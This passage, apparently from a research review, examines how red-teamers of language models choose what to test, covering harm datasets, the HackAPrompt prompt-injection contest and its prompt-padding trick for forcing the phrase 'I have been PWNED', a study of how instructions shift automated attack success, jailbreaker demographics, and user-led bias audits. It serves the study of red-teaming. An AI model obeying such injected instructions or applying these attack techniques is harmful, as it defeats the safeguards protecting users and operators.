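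The datasets also don't account for who is using the model and where. Participants generally assessed risk for the whole population, without considering children or older adults separately. One participant asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would damage his eyesight. The English reply was harsh and sarcastic, and warned that he would inevitably ruin his vision. The Chinese reply told him not to worry and to use his phone freely. A researcher who read only the English reply would not see that the model could also be too reassuring.

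Choosing what to include involves ranking harms. One participant used mostly prompts about illegal activity because they were "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Inie and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, often worried about misinformation. Being straightforward may matter as much as being important, since a researcher can recognise instructions for a robbery more easily than a plausible lie.

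Ten participants reused existing datasets, usually along with the original makers' ideas of harm. They rarely questioned those ideas, though one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with how the makers had labelled them. Another found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. A researcher who is worried about misinformation can therefore end up testing for robbery instead, because the dataset's makers found robbery easy to label.

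### When an organiser chooses the target

Contest organisers can get thousands of people to look for a failure that few would have looked for on their own. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten challenges gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. Contestants had to make the model produce the phrase "I have been PWNED" (gamers' slang for being beaten) or reveal a hidden key.

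The organisers chose these goals because a computer could judge them and because they didn't want to generate anything truly harmful. They argued that someone who can make a model write an arbitrary phrase may also be able to make it write toxic text or a dangerous command. This is only partly convincing, because the phrase is harmless. A translation bot that writes it has ignored its instructions, but the attacker didn't have to overcome any safety training. The contest therefore tested resistance to prompt injection much better than it tested refusals of dangerous requests.

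The fixed phrase also affected which attacks people invented. Some models produced the phrase and then kept writing, so contestants learned to pad the prompt with thousands of characters, which left the model little room to add anything after the phrase. Someone who wanted a drug recipe would have little use for this trick, since they would want the model to keep writing.

Schulhoff and colleagues saw contestants respond to incentives when choosing a model. They expected GPT-3 to be the most popular, because it was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. But in the contest's practice area, contestants sent only 55,854 prompts to GPT-3, compared with 276,506 to ChatGPT and 227,801 to FlanT5-XXL. The contest doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate $2,000 prize for the best entry using FlanT5-XXL. These rewards probably account for much of the difference, although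 some contestants also said that FlanT5-XXL was easier to fool on the early challenges.

The organisers identified six things an attacker might want. The contest directly tested whether attackers could get a model to reveal its instructions, and it tested two other goals by proxy. It didn't test whether they could recover private training data, run up an application's costs or make it unavailable to other users, so contestants who were curious about private data earned no points for looking for it.

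### Changing only the instructions

Instructions can redirect testers even without a prize. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Anthropic once told its paid testers simply to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers named one kind of risk and divided it into subcategories.

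To find out how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisers had written for people. They had a language model rewrite each set for every combination of three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) and three levels of detail, making 45 versions in all. For bodily harm, the broadest version named physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the narrowest the manufacture of a particular poison.

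A language model then wrote 100 attacks for each version, and the researchers used them against five other models or copies of models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Technical failures reduced the number of results to 20,812.

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad description of the harm | 18.3% |
| Middle level of detail | 16.1% |
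| Very specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of detail differed greatly between harms. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. The most specific instructions worked best only for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in a well-defended model. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target with published weights, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad instructions to 5.3% with the most specific ones.

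The results for length, examples and definitions are weaker evidence because these properties came with the original instructions, whereas the researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail. There were only five original instructions, so the ones with examples may have worked better for some other reason, such as clearer writing.

The kind of harm attackers looked for affected their success nearly as much as the model they attacked. In Feffer and colleagues' statistical analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. An organiser who reports that a model resisted 85% of attacks therefore needs to say which kinds of harm the attackers had to look for.

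All the attackers in this experiment were language models. The experiment tests how instructions affect automated attacks, so it can't show how curiosity, enjoyment or worry affects people. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with human participants.

People might respond less to instructions than a model does, because they can ignore them. P13, for example, set out to get a fight scene but was happy to get hugs instead. People might also respond more if, for instance, an example made it hard to think of anything else. Examples could then raise a contest's success rate while making everyone look for the same failure. Feffer and colleagues plausibly argue that instructions limit which harms people can find in an exercise, but their main measure was how often attacks succeeded, which doesn't show how many different failures the attackers found.

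### Who volunteers

The people who attack models for fun or in public are mostly men, at least in the two main studies of their motives. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 24 of whom were men. In Grosse and Ebert's British survey, women made up 42.2% of regular chatbot users but only 26% of jailbreakers. About 16% of the women in the survey had tried to get past a refusal, compared with 32% of the men.

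Inie and colleagues' suggestion that women may be less interested in tinkering was a hypothesis for later research, and they didn't test it.

Willingness to be interviewed doesn't explain much of the gender gap. Four of the twelve practitioners who weren't men agreed, a slightly higher rate than the 22 of 76 that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues got. Inie and colleagues don't report how many men turned them down. Even if all twelve had accepted, they would have been only 12 of 36 participants. The researchers had approached few women in the first place, perhaps because few women posted jailbreaks in the forums where they looked, though some may have been attacking models without posting about it.

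The British survey gives the tinkering explanation some support. Men of all ages were much more likely than women to use chatbots in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment. Among the jailbreakers, 21 of the 60 women (35%) gave fun as a reason, compared with about 58% of the 168 men. Grosse and Ebert found no significant difference between men's and women's motives when they compared the overall mix of answers. The gap for fun alone is wider than chance would usually produce, but choosing the widest gap after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

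But tinkering should matter much less to someone who just wants an answer, and men were also more likely to jailbreak for that reason. About 16% of all the men surveyed had done so to get information, compared with 9% of the women. About 19% of the men and 5.5% of the women had done so for fun. A taste for tinkering could explain why the gap is wider for fun, but something else probably contributes to both gaps.

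Women may have had less reason to jailbreak chatbots because they asked for different things and were refused less often. The paper doesn't give the number of refusals for men and women separately. Grosse and Ebert also found no effect of gender in a regression that included age, skill and other characteristics. But the regression as a whole didn't predict jailbreaking, so it is poor evidence that gender makes no difference.

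Another possibility is that women are interested in finding failures but less interested in the kind jailbreakers usually look for. For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) recruited 23 people to look for harmful behaviour in systems such as Google Images. Women made up 61% of the group and men 30%, even though the team invited every man who completed their screening form. The researchers think harmful bias and discrimination may have seemed less relevant to people who aren't affected by them.

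This is a serious problem for any claim that women don't enjoy probing technology. It doesn't settle the matter, because DeVos and colleagues paid their participants, advertised through local community groups and a jobs site as well as social media, and weren't studying language models. A fairer test would advertise the same jailbreaking session to one group of people, describing it to some as a game and to others as a search for discrimination, and compare who signed up.

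### How experience guides the search

DeVos and colleagues first watched each participant search Google Images for harmful results while thinking aloud. Participants then kept a diary for 14 days, recording problems they came across or went looking for, and some met in groups to discuss what they had found. They submitted 160 reports on subjects including race, disability, religion and body type.

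In a study by DeVos and colleagues, users' own experiences of bias, and what they had seen of it elsewhere, strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted the results. The study also describes an earlier case in which users noticed that searching for "unprofessional hairstyles" brought up mostly photographs of Black women. Someone whose manager has criticised her hair has a reason to try that search, which an engineer testing the system might never think of.

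Experience therefore affects what people choose to test when they have a goal in mind. Two people may both want to find bias, but one starts with hairstyles and the other with the names of criminals. Experience may also motivate people to look for failures. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 for each diary report, up to $30 per person, so they paid for at most 138 reports from the 23 participants. Participants sent in at least 22 more for no extra money.

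The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people who had experienced a particular bias found more of it than others would have. Such experience isn't essential, since P09, who made the grid of attacks and identities, is a man who looked for failures involving gender as well as race. But his grid could include only the groups he thought to list. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about technical experts, whose tests are limited to the hypotheses that occur to them. Ordinary users see a system's effects in settings that the experts never encounter.

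Without a list, users may also search less consistently. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that the many people searching this way might not share a goal, or even have an explicit one. They may find something nobody had planned for, but leave whole categories untested without anyone noticing.

People's experience also affects how seriously they take a result. Kim and colleagues' participants tried to make chatbots insult graduates of universities like their own, and many had joined to learn about AI's hidden dangers. The researchers think the same insults might have seemed shocking but distant if they had been about another group. P10, who didn't think anyone cared whether an AI said racist things, might have ranked harms differently after reading insults about himself.

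People who have suffered a harm can find failures that other volunteers miss, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that recruiting them can become exploitative. Those with the most relevant experience may find the work the most painful, and a company can benefit from their reports without paying for them. DeVos and colleagues paid each participant up to $75.
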